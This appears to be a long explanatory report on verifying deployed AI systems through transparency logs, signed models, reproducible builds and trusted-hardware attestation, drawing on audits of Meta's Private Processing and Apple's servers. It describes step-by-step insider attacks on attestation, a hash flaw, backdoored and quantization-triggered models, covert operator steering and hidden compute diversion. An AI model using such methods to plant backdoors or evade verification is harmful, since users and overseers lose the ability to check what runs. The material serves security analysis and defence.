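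| Basis for trusting the hardware | Apple's security chip | Google's Titan chip, with Intel's and NVIDIA's protections |
| Defence against tampered machines | Apple images the components and seals each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks | An append-only ledger lists every machine in the fleet |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| What Apple promises to publish | Every production image | Every program |

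The promise to users stayed the same, but Apple no longer makes all the hardware behind it. On the original servers, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the buildings. On Google's servers, at least two independent vendors must back the attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised, so an attacker who subverts one vendor's security chip should still fail. This requires more hardware and software from more companies, and any of it may contain flaws.

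Some of the added software is open to inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that runs the host machines. InfoQ reports in *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) that the GPUs are from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Apple said at the announcement that the Google servers would gain the full protections gradually over a summer preview, so the first users had less protection than the finished design offers.

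### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, which also keeps Meta's AI models from summarising them. Private Processing is meant to let a model read the messages without letting Meta do so. According to Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), the models run in TEEs on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs attached. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log, and another such company, Fastly, runs the relay that hides users' addresses. Each request goes first to a program called the orchestrator, which passes it to one or more models and returns the result. The phone checks the orchestrator, and the orchestrator makes the same checks on the models' servers.

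Meta has divided the log into twelve sections so that each part of the system can change on its own schedule. Some sections hold hashes of the programs, and others cover the weights, the system prompts, the thresholds for integrity checks and a list of trending topics. When a server loads one of these artifacts, its attestation includes proof that the artifact was logged. Meta therefore cannot switch to an unlogged prompt while leaving the logged program in place.

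Bakos Lang and colleagues considered two ways Meta might attack its own users. It could add hidden instructions to the text the model receives, such as an order to include a link that would send the conversation elsewhere when clicked. It could also swap the model's weights. They concluded that the attestation would expose a change to the program that assembles the text, and that the server would detect swapped weights as it started up.

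Outsiders can inspect only some of what the log lists. Meta releases the programs, the list of withdrawn versions and the list of authorised machines to eligible researchers. It keeps the weights and prompts private, so outsiders can see from the hashes that a prompt has changed but cannot read the new one. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the benefit of logging private artifacts harder to argue for. They suggested depositing copies with a third party, who could later show exactly what had been running. An auditor with only a hash would then have a file to compare with it.

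Cloudflare's log is also simpler than the transparency logs described earlier. Bakos Lang and colleagues objected that Meta's documents referred to "inclusion proofs", although Cloudflare only signed each hash and the phone never checked it against a Merkle tree. In its revised paper, Meta calls them "transparency proofs" and acknowledges in a footnote that the log does not use a Merkle tree. Users therefore depend on Cloudflare to keep the list complete and unaltered, because a signature on one entry cannot show that the others are still there.

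The design makes patching routine. Meta plans a new base image every week to pick up the latest operating-system fixes, and it updates models as needed. To install a new version, it starts fresh virtual machines, moves traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. It never replaces a program inside a running machine, because the attestation would no longer match the software. If a fix arrives under a confidentiality agreement, Meta installs it as soon as possible and withholds the image until the agreement allows publication, typically for up to 90 days but sometimes longer.

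### Two audits of Meta's system

Meta commissioned two audits before launch, and both firms published their reports in August 2025. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the system in the first half of that year, mostly reading source code. It covered the phone apps, the relay protocol, attestation, the proofs from the log, the prompts and the choice of models. It made 21 findings and rated the most notable as medium risk. Meta fixed 16, left one low-risk finding open because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four.

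The second firm, Trail of Bits, assigned six consultants for most of February 2025. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, report 12 engineer-weeks of work, with two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. They made 28 findings, eight of them high severity. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight left unresolved were all low severity or informational.

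Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* says Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but in the full report, two of the eight high-severity findings were only partly resolved.

The two totals are hard to compare because the firms used different scales. For example, both found that old versions never expired, but NCC Group rated this a medium risk and Trail of Bits rated it informational. Other findings were that the hashes missed some files, the hardware checks were weak, and the images were difficult to rebuild from source.

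The audits support the basic design. Hess and colleagues confirmed that the WhatsApp app refuses to connect to servers that show signs of tampering, and they found no indication that Meta could read user data during processing. They also found serious mistakes in a system that a large company had built to resist its own staff, which suggests that less careful operators will make similar ones. Both auditing firms had access to non-public source code, so an outside researcher would have had more trouble finding the same flaws.

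An audit also goes out of date when the software is free to change. Trail of Bits finished checking Meta's fixes on 23 May 2025. If Meta has kept to its weekly schedule, it had released about 80 more base images by early December 2026. The log should list them all, but somebody has to examine each one. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish tools for running the images on ordinary cloud services and commit to a maximum delay before releasing each image. If Meta has to withhold an image for longer, they want an outside reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result.

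### Signing models that people download

Many people download a model's weights and run them on their own machines. They need to know whether they have the files that the developer released, but they don't need an attestation from a distant server. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), reports that several models shared in 2023 and early 2024 contained malicious code that could steal data or install a back door. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, already let developers sign their uploads with an older tool called GPG. Few did, probably because they had to look after the keys themselves and signing slowed the upload.

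The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a newer specification for signing models. The developer's software hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) explains that the files can be any type and the signature is stored separately, so the method works with every model format. Someone who needs only one of several formats can check the files for that format without downloading the rest.

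Developers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a public signing service that spares them from keeping a long-term key. Sigstore confirms the developer's identity through an existing account, issues a short-lived certificate and logs the signature. Each log entry contains the identity, the certificate and the signature, but not the model's weights. According to transparency.dev, only the owner of the identity can tell whether a logged signature is theirs. A thief who takes over a developer's account can sign a doctored model that passes every check, and the theft may go unnoticed unless the developer watches the log.

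A developer can sign software with a private key without logging the signature, so users cannot tell whether the same key has also signed a doctored version. Microsoft is addressing this weakness in its own software with Signing Transparency, a preview service that records every signature in an append-only log.

OpenSSF wants model-sharing platforms to sign models automatically when developers publish them and check the signatures when users download the models. There seems to be no public count of how many models carried such signatures in 2026. Experience with GPG suggests that most developers won't sign unless the platform automates nearly all of the process.

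### Manifests for the tools that agents call

AI agents also call outside tools, such as databases and payment services, and a log of an agent's own software does not cover those calls. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that does not itself require signed requests. The system that Jamshidi and colleagues propose, described earlier, covers these calls by signing and logging a manifest, or structured description, of each one.

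The manifest separates what the user can see, such as the task "risk analysis", from details meant for the system, such as the choice of model. The system puts the fields in a standard order so that manifests with the same content always have the same hash. A manifest must be signed before it can run.

Jamshidi and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of getting a bad manifest accepted as

$$P_{\text{attack}} \le 2^{-\lambda} + \frac{\varepsilon}{T} + 2^{-\kappa}$$

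where λ and κ measure the strength of the signature and the hash, *T* is how long a manifest stays valid, and ε is the uncertainty in timing from clock errors and network delays. With modern cryptography, the first and last terms are practically zero. If manifests last 60 seconds and the timing is uncertain by half a second, the middle term is about 0.8 per cent.

Extending the validity period to ten minutes would cut that figure to 0.08 per cent, even though an attacker would have ten times as long to reuse a captured manifest. The formula therefore seems to count only expired manifests accepted because of timing errors, not reuse within the validity period. In tests, the system rejected more than 98.7 per cent of expired, malformed, replayed and rule-breaking manifests, so up to 13 in every 1,000 bad requests could still reach a tool.

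The sample manifest in the paper names the tool but does not include a hash of its code. The tool's owner could therefore change what it does without changing the manifest, unless the owner also logged each version. Unlike Apple and Meta, which designed their systems to withstand their own staff, Jamshidi and colleagues exclude malicious insiders from their analysis. They also exclude compromised AI systems. They suggest covering both cases by adding TEEs, signatures that require several parties, and independent monitors.

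## The case that a matching record proves little about an AI

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but users usually want to know other things, such as whether an AI will keep their messages private or slip advertising into its advice. Sceptics argue that a match helps answer such questions only if several other things are true, and that outsiders can check few of them. Allen and colleagues list the idea that transparent AI is trustworthy AI among the field's common misconceptions, and cite a popular IBM blog post as an example.

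### A record of origin is a claim

If a developer states on a blockchain that it trained a medical model only on licensed journals, the blockchain preserves the statement and its date but can't show whether the developer also used pirated textbooks. Allen and colleagues describe the same problem with ledgers that label images as human-made or AI-generated. Another program has to supply the label, and if that program is wrong, the ledger preserves the mistake permanently. Cameras that sign their photographs don't solve this, because someone can use one to photograph an AI-generated image on a good monitor.

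Auditors can sometimes check a claim about how something was made by making it again, but this doesn't work for large language models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of models with published weights, data and training code, explains that training twice with the same code and data gives different weights. An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights therefore can't tell whether the developer lied. Few organisations could afford to retrain a model anyway.

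Allen and colleagues conclude that checking weights against a training process is infeasible even in principle. That seems too strong, since Zingg and colleagues cite a method that has worked for models with about a billion parameters, although the auditor needs a lot of computing power. They consider proof-of-learning, an older method, too fragile to rely on, and cryptographic proofs of training too expensive for the developer. A developer can also train a model inside a TEE, which signs a statement identifying the code, the data and the resulting weights. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, and the auditor has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer.

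A ledger can at least make some kinds of cheating harder. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish the hash of a dataset on a dated public ledger before training, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which documents to train on and in what order. If this selects a tenth of the dataset, a developer who wants 100 poisoned documents in the training run would have to plant about 1,000, which gives inspectors more to find. But nobody could yet confirm that the developer trained on the chosen documents.

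An unproven claim still has some value once the developer can't change it. If evidence of the pirated textbooks comes out in a lawsuit, the developer can't pretend to have disclosed them all along.

### Source code and the program built from it

Reviewers prefer to read source code, but the hash in the log belongs to the program that engineers built from it. Two people who build the same source usually get slightly different files, because the build tools insert details such as the time and the folder name. Developers can make a build reproducible by removing these details and recording whatever else affects the result. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare its hash with the one in the log. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, tests this by building each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In one recent release, more than 96 per cent of packages were identical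 both times.

When Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing in early 2025, outsiders could not rebuild the server images, and Hess and colleagues rated this a high-severity problem. Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, by hand and fetched it from internal storage. The auditors described how one of those engineers could exploit this:

1. The engineer alters the bootloader so that it checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash when it loads the rest of the system.
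2. The altered bootloader goes out with a legitimate update. It behaves normally in tests, so Meta approves the new image and logs its hash.
3. The engineer makes a malicious start-up file and keeps adjusting it until the first 4 bytes of its hash match those of the real one. This takes about 2<sup>32</sup> attempts, or 4.3 billion, which one ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2<sup>256</sup>.
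4. The engineer starts a server with the malicious file and extracts users' data. Phones accept the server because its image is in the log.

Eventual transparency depends on somebody finding the bad code, but Hess and colleagues thought a change like this one was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered", even by Meta's own security engineers. If that is right, the log would have recorded the attack without helping anyone notice it.

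Meta then automated its builds. Every program in an image now comes from source code under version control or has its hash on a controlled list, so an engineer who adds a hand-built bootloader leaves a trace inside the company. Outsiders still can't rebuild the whole image. Hess and colleagues therefore called the problem partly resolved, and Trail of Bits wrote in April 2026 that full reproducibility remained challenging. The security blog flyingpenguin makes the same complaint about Apple's servers in Google's data centres in *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*. Intel has done better with the software modules behind its TEEs. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* reports that these modules are open source and have reproducible builds. But they are much smaller than a complete server image.

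Researchers can also examine the built program directly. This is slower than reading source code, although AI tools that reconstruct source from built programs are making it easier. If the operator publishes the program image, the log guarantees that it is the one that served users. An engineer who tampers with a bootloader therefore leaves evidence that a more careful reviewer might find years later.

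### The compressed model that people run

Developers usually sign a model's weights at full precision, but many people who run models on their own computers download a compressed, or quantized, copy. Quantization divides the weights into small blocks and replaces each weight with a short code. Each block has a scale, and multiplying a code by its block's scale gives roughly the original weight. If the scale is 0.02, the code 3 stands for 0.06. Codes of about 4 bits shrink a model of 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to between 4 and 5.

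A compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but this proves only who made it. That person is often a volunteer unconnected with the developer, and could sign a sabotaged copy just as easily. To show that the compressed file is faithful to the original, somebody has to compress the original again and get exactly the same file.

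*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often publishers record enough for outsiders to recreate a compressed model file bit for bit. In August 2026, the study took the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one representative file in each collection, the study checked whether the publisher had recorded everything needed: the original weights, the compression settings, any calibration data, and details of the computer and software used. None of the 198 collections had a complete record.

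That zero is less damning than it looks, because GGUF has no field for recording how somebody built the compression software, so no file could have passed on its own metadata. Liu and Tsai also read the publishers' written descriptions, and found that 19 gave the software release but none gave the compiler or the type of processor. The original weights and calibration data were much easier to get. Outsiders could obtain both for 148 of the 198 collections by a generous standard, and for 111 by a stricter one that required the publisher to supply a full-precision file in the same collection.

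They then tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections, all by one publisher. They matched one using only the information in the publisher's descriptions. When they supplied two missing settings, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an ARM processor, the type in phones and recent Macs. The eighth file came from an older release of the software, and they never found the settings that produced it.

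One missing setting was the recipe that assigns different levels of compression to different parts of the model. The other was how the software rounds numbers. A processor that multiplies two numbers and adds a third can round after each step or only at the end. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.02 − 1.02, which is 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. Tiny differences like this can change the scale the software chooses for a block, which changes the bytes in the file.

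A compressed file of one small model contained 335 arrays of weights. On an ARM processor, Liu and Tsai matched 140 of them using the published description, 193 after adding the recipe, and all 335 after also changing the rounding.

If untampered copies of a model differ slightly, a saboteur can hide changes within that variation. Liu and Tsai estimated that someone could scatter about 2 million small changes across a model with 1.5 billion parameters without exceeding the variation between untampered copies. They also tried a targeted attack on the part of the model that represents individual words. Using changes too small for their statistical tests to detect, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tested.

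Most of this is easy to fix. A single compiler option makes the rounding consistent, and it had no measurable effect on quality in the model tested. In September 2026, llama.cpp, the main program for this work, still did not use that option by default. The publisher also has to release the exact calibration file. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using it changed 141 of the 335 arrays.

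One proposal is that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything that went into it. Volunteers would then recreate the compressed file and post their results, good or bad, in a transparency log. An append-only ledger would help here because nobody could quietly delete a report of a mismatch.

### What the hash leaves out

Hess and colleagues also found a mistake in the way Meta hashed its private artifacts, such as weights and prompts. Each artifact is a folder of files. Meta's software hashed the contents of each file, sorted those hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the result. The names determined the order but didn't go into the hash.

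The auditors gave an example with two prompts, one for summarising long conversations and one for short ones:

| Position | File name in the original folder | File name in the altered folder | Contents in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summarize_long_conversations.json | ignored.json | LONG PROMPT |
| 2 | summarize_short_conversations.json | summarize_long_conversations.json | SHORT PROMPT |

Both folders have the same hash:

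$$H\big(H(\text{LONG PROMPT}) \,\|\, H(\text{SHORT PROMPT})\big)$$

With the altered folder, the server would use the short prompt for long conversations, and the log would show no change. An insider could do worse by adding a malicious file to a folder of genuine weights under a name that the server ignores, so reviewers might not look at the file closely. The insider could then rename the files, keeping their order, so that the server loaded the malicious one as the model. Renaming can't add contents that were absent from the logged folder, which is probably why the auditors rated the flaw low severity.

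When the auditors found the flaw, Meta's servers loaded models from a type of file that can run code as it opens, so an attacker who swapped a file might have taken over the server. Meta has since moved to software that doesn't accept those files, but the naming flaw remained. The auditors list it as resolved in their report's summary, but as unresolved in both the detailed finding and the review of Meta's fixes. Meta replied that code review and access controls made the attack less feasible while it considered a longer-term solution. The auditors suggested packing each folder into a single archive that preserves the names, and hashing that archive.

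Meta's servers also read some settings after the processor computed the hash of the image. According to Trail of Bits, an insider could have used one of these settings to load malicious code at start-up, and the attestation would still have matched. Meta fixed this by restricting which settings its servers accept and what they can contain.

An operator can also leave part of the system out of the log altogether. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, considers an operator who publishes the hash of a model's weights but adjusts its choice of words as it runs. A language model gives every possible next word *w* a probability, and the operator can change it like this:

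$$P_{\text{served}}(w) \propto P_{\text{model}}(w)\, e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

Here *s*(*w*) is a score the operator gives the word, and λ controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend two brands of car. If the operator sets λ*s* to 1.39 for the first brand and 0 for the second, the first becomes four times as likely as the second, and its share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The weights are unchanged, so their hash still matches.

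Camargo proves that an operator can produce any mix of words this way, as long as the model already gave each word some chance. Another developer could train the same 80 per cent preference into the weights, and a customer who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two systems apart. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that any large provider secretly steers its models.

This is a good argument for logging more of the system. Camargo wants operators to publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the sources the model consults, any steering rules and the method of choosing words. Even with a log as broad as Meta's, an operator could put the bias in a private prompt. A hash can't be used to determine whether the new version is fair, so someone with access would have to judge that.

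### Behaviour that nobody can read from the weights

A model might still contain a backdoor even if the log covers every artifact, the hashes include everything they should, and outsiders can rebuild the programs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, the model might write secure code for most customers but insert a flaw when it sees a certain company's name.

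In ordinary software, a programmer can read the instruction that creates a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues point out that weights have no such clear link to behaviour, and that the training data is too large to inspect thoroughly. A few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, and an attacker can encrypt the harmful material so that it makes sense only when the trigger appears. Detectors catch some poisoned models but often miss those that misbehave without a trigger. Researchers have also proved that, in theory, an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can detect, even with full access to the weights. Allen and colleagues likewise say that no generally effective test exists.

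Some attacks would pass even the exact comparison that Liu and Tsai recommend. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after somebody compresses it. That person compresses it honestly, and every hash matches.

Finding a backdoor may not reveal who planted it. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so a guilty developer can blame a stranger who posted poisoned text there.

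Zingg and colleagues' comparison is somewhat generous to software, and they acknowledge that serious flaws in open-source programs have gone unnoticed for years. Still, a reviewer who finds a suspicious line of code can usually work out what it does, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a model's weights.

Allen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to records of individual answers. A ledger entry saying that a model gave an answer doesn't show that it did. A trusted execution environment (TEE) or a computationally intensive cryptographic proof could show that, but the answer might still be wrong or harmful.

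Zingg and colleagues do accept that a hash published on a blockchain lets people confirm that their copy of an open model is genuine. This defeats an attacker who puts a poisoned copy of a popular model on a lookalike website, although they note that many users won't bother to check. Software can check for them. Code Verify, a browser extension that Cloudflare and WhatsApp have worked on together since 2022, compares the code running on WhatsApp's website with a published hash.

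Logging is also meant to deter cheating, but Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters it well when the chance of discovery is low, and they worry that openness may give users a false sense of security. They are probably right about backdoors in weights. But an operator who secretly swaps in a cheaper or less safe model will fail the hash check, even if nobody understands either model. An insider who plants a backdoor also has to leave it in a logged version. If the operator keeps the file, investigators can return to it with better detectors and find out when the backdoor first appeared.

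The record also makes safety tests more useful. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can submit one version for testing and serve another, and the testers would have no reliable way to tell. If the log and the attestation cover the whole system, customers can check that they are using the same weights, prompt and programs that the testers examined, and can see when any of these change. An operator that edits its system prompt every week would therefore have to repeat at least some of the tests every week, or admit that the published results describe an older version.

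## The case for trusted hardware

A log lists the versions an operator has released, but it can't show which one a server is running now or keep the software and users' messages secret. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can do both. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. A hospital could rent a server from Microsoft and rely on its Intel chip to keep patients' records hidden from Microsoft.

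Allen and colleagues compare systems of this kind by integrity (nobody tampered with the computation), confidentiality and availability. A public blockchain has integrity and is very hard to shut down, but everyone can read it. A TEE has integrity and confidentiality, but its owner can unplug it. Some systems combine the two, and the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks now use trusted computing for nearly half of them.

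Confidentiality also protects the owner of a model. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how a developer can run a model on someone else's servers without giving away the weights. The developer sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only after checking that the right program is running in a genuine TEE. The decrypted copy stays inside the TEE, whereas Carlson's ledger had no control over a module once somebody decrypted it on an ordinary machine.

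### From start-up to a signed report

Early TEEs protected one program at a time and needed software written specially for them. Newer ones from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so they can run ordinary AI software. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines on a server and can normally read their memory. In a TEE, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor can then read only encrypted data, though it can still track which parts of memory the virtual machine uses and when.

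Attestation then works as follows:

1. As the machine starts, the system hashes each component before running it. The processor combines each hash with the previous result to produce a running value called the measurement.
2. The verifier, such as a user's phone, sends a nonce, which is a random number it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the version of its own firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.
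4. The server returns the report with a chain of certificates. These show that the signing key belongs to a chip into which the maker fused a secret during manufacture.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that the measurement matches a value it already accepts.

The measurement in step 1 grows like a hash chain:

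$$M_{\text{new}} = H\big(M_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component})\big)$$

An altered component therefore changes the final value. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the core of the signed report as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

where *sk* is the chip's secret signing key. Because the nonce is new each time, an attacker can't answer with a report saved from last week.

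The main processor's TEE doesn't cover a GPU's separate memory, so NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own identity and produce their own attestation. The virtual machine can fetch the GPU's attestation and send it to the verifier along with its own. The two processors encrypt everything that passes between them.

### Where the expected value comes from

Someone who rents a server to run their own program can work out the expected measurement in advance, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, lists a free tool for this. A WhatsApp user can't, because Meta built the program. The report gives the user's phone a valid signature on a hash, but the phone can't check whether that hash belongs to a program that protects messages or one that copies them.

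With a log, researchers can examine the listed programs, and Meta can't secretly tell one person to expect a different value from everyone else. Deployed systems therefore pair a TEE with a log.

The measurement mostly describes how the machine started. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the operating system later could replace a program or change a setting, and the original measurement would still match. Designers respond by building the image without remote login, tools for installing software, or anything else that could change the system while it runs.

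### Gaps in Meta's attestation

The Trail of Bits audit of Meta's Private Processing found several ways to defeat attestation without breaking any cryptography. One used the start-up settings described earlier, which Meta's servers read after the measurement. Another used tables describing the machine's hardware, which the hypervisor supplied and the measurement didn't cover. According to Trail of Bits, false tables could have given an attacker access to protected memory while the attestation still matched. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

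The auditors also found that WhatsApp checked the firmware version incorrectly. AMD regularly fixes flaws in its firmware, and the app was supposed to refuse servers that lacked the fixes. But the app relied on the version number that the firmware reported, and an attacker who had taken over old firmware could make it report a newer version. The app now checks the number against a certificate signed by AMD.

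Before the audit, Meta's attestations also had no nonce or timestamp. An attacker who broke into a single TEE could have saved its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta now puts a random number from the phone's connection into each attestation.

That repair seems incomplete. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on relay attacks, in which a phone checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media names Meta's system among those affected, and a draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, lists Meta's random number among the methods analysed.

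In a message in the IETF TLS mailing list thread *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, the researchers attribute the problem to performing attestation while the two sides are still setting up the connection. They want the attestation tied to a value derived from the connection. Trail of Bits had recommended something similar to developers in general.

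Trail of Bits concluded that the faults it found were in Meta's implementation, not in the idea of a TEE. That is fair, and Meta fixed most of the faults in software within months, but flaws in the hardware are harder to fix.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that begin with attaching a small device to a server's memory. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. DDRop followed in September 2026.

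| Attack | Memory | What the researchers achieved | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Attacked an Intel TEE's secrets, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Broke protections on Intel and AMD servers | Both: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Extracted an Intel attestation key and secrets from an AMD virtual machine | Both: out of scope |
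| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Took control of protected Intel virtual machines and forged attestations, with more limited effects on AMD | Both: out of scope |

These attacks are cheap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The parts for *DDRop* cost $159, and an attacker needs only one brief visit to install them (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, suggests that maintenance staff or a government could get such access, and says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

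Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing one user's data. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date status, and could then sign false reports for software running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer. Logging doesn't expose the false reports, because the forger can copy the hash of a genuine, logged program into them.

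AMD and Intel say their server TEEs were never meant to withstand such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel did suggest a stronger memory-protection mode after WireTap and Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode stops some of what DDRop can do, but that an attacker could still pass off a malicious virtual machine as a trusted one.

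The weakness comes from a decision about memory size. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so repeated values are recognisable. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads back is current. Intel's older TEE for personal computers resisted such attacks, but Chuang and colleagues say it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. A 140-gigabyte model could not have run in the older TEE. Intel has told the researchers that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

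Users can instead refuse machines that an attacker might possess. Some services now check that a server is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, so a key from a second-hand processor shouldn't work against WhatsApp, though a key from a listed machine still would. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, but the operator usually employs the guards, and users want a TEE because they don't fully trust the operator. Protection is stronger when one company guards the machines and another approves the software, as with Apple's servers at Google, because an attack by either company would probably need the other's help.

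### Attacks through software alone

Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that lets whoever controls an AMD server run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers could recover a secret key from a single faulty signature. Another flaw in AMD's processors, Fabricked, let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations, and Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

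AMD released updates for both. In December 2025, it also released firmware updates for an attack that required physical access, though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the TEE's intended protection. Intel has also fixed flaws in its TEE's firmware, but it left developers to prevent one leak, described in Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), by writing programs whose memory use doesn't reveal secrets. Those developers include the people who write AI software, few of whom specialize in this.

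An update helps only if the verifier can tell who has installed it. AMD's chips have signing keys tied to particular firmware versions, so WhatsApp can check a version against AMD's certificate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed for these keys from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. Someone with a chip's seed could presumably sign as if that chip had the latest firmware. If so, the check that Meta added after its audit is unreliable for Milan, and a verifier would have to refuse Milan processors or trust whoever has had control of them.

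### What each kind of repair requires

How quickly an operator can fix a flaw depends on which layer contains it.

| Location of the flaw | Who can fix it | What the fix requires |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's software | The operator | A new image, which has a new measurement and needs a new log entry |
| The processor's firmware | The chip maker | Operators install the update, and verifiers stop accepting older versions |
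| The memory encryption in the chip | The chip maker, in a later design | Operators buy new processors |

Any change to the measured software changes the measurement, and the log lets phones accept the new value without an app update. But Trail of Bits says that the WhatsApp app's source code sets the minimum firmware version. So to reject servers with a newly discovered firmware flaw, Meta has to release a new version of the app, and phones without the update will continue to accept the old firmware.

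Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat old firmware as insecure as soon as a fix exists. This would cut off every server that hadn't yet installed the fix. The StackWarp flaw shows how long patching can take. AMD released updates in July and October 2025, before the flaw was public, and planned to release updates for some embedded processors in April 2026. During those months, an outsider who saw a valid attestation had no reason to suspect a problem.

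### What an attestation doesn't cover

Chip makers also have to keep their own keys safe. Anyone who obtains a maker's signing key, or can order the maker to use it, could produce valid attestations for chips that don't exist. A person who wants to keep messages from an app's operator may find that risk acceptable. Two governments checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty probably wouldn't, especially if all the chip makers were in one of their countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

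An attestation also covers only one virtual machine. The owner of a server can run an approved model in one and a forbidden model in another, and the approved one can't detect it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, that secretly diverts 1 per cent of its capacity. The hidden share performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. To reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit in a proposed treaty on AI training, it would need

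$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Inspectors would therefore need both attestations from the approved programs and some way to account for nearly all of a data centre's computing power, such as measuring its electricity use.

### The cost in speed

A TEE slows an AI model mainly by encrypting data as it moves. When a model fits on one GPU, the slowdown should be small, because the weights cross from the main processor to the GPU only once, at start-up. After that, a 2,000-word request adds only about 12 kilobytes, and the answer is usually smaller. The slowdown should be greater for the largest models, which run across many GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results.

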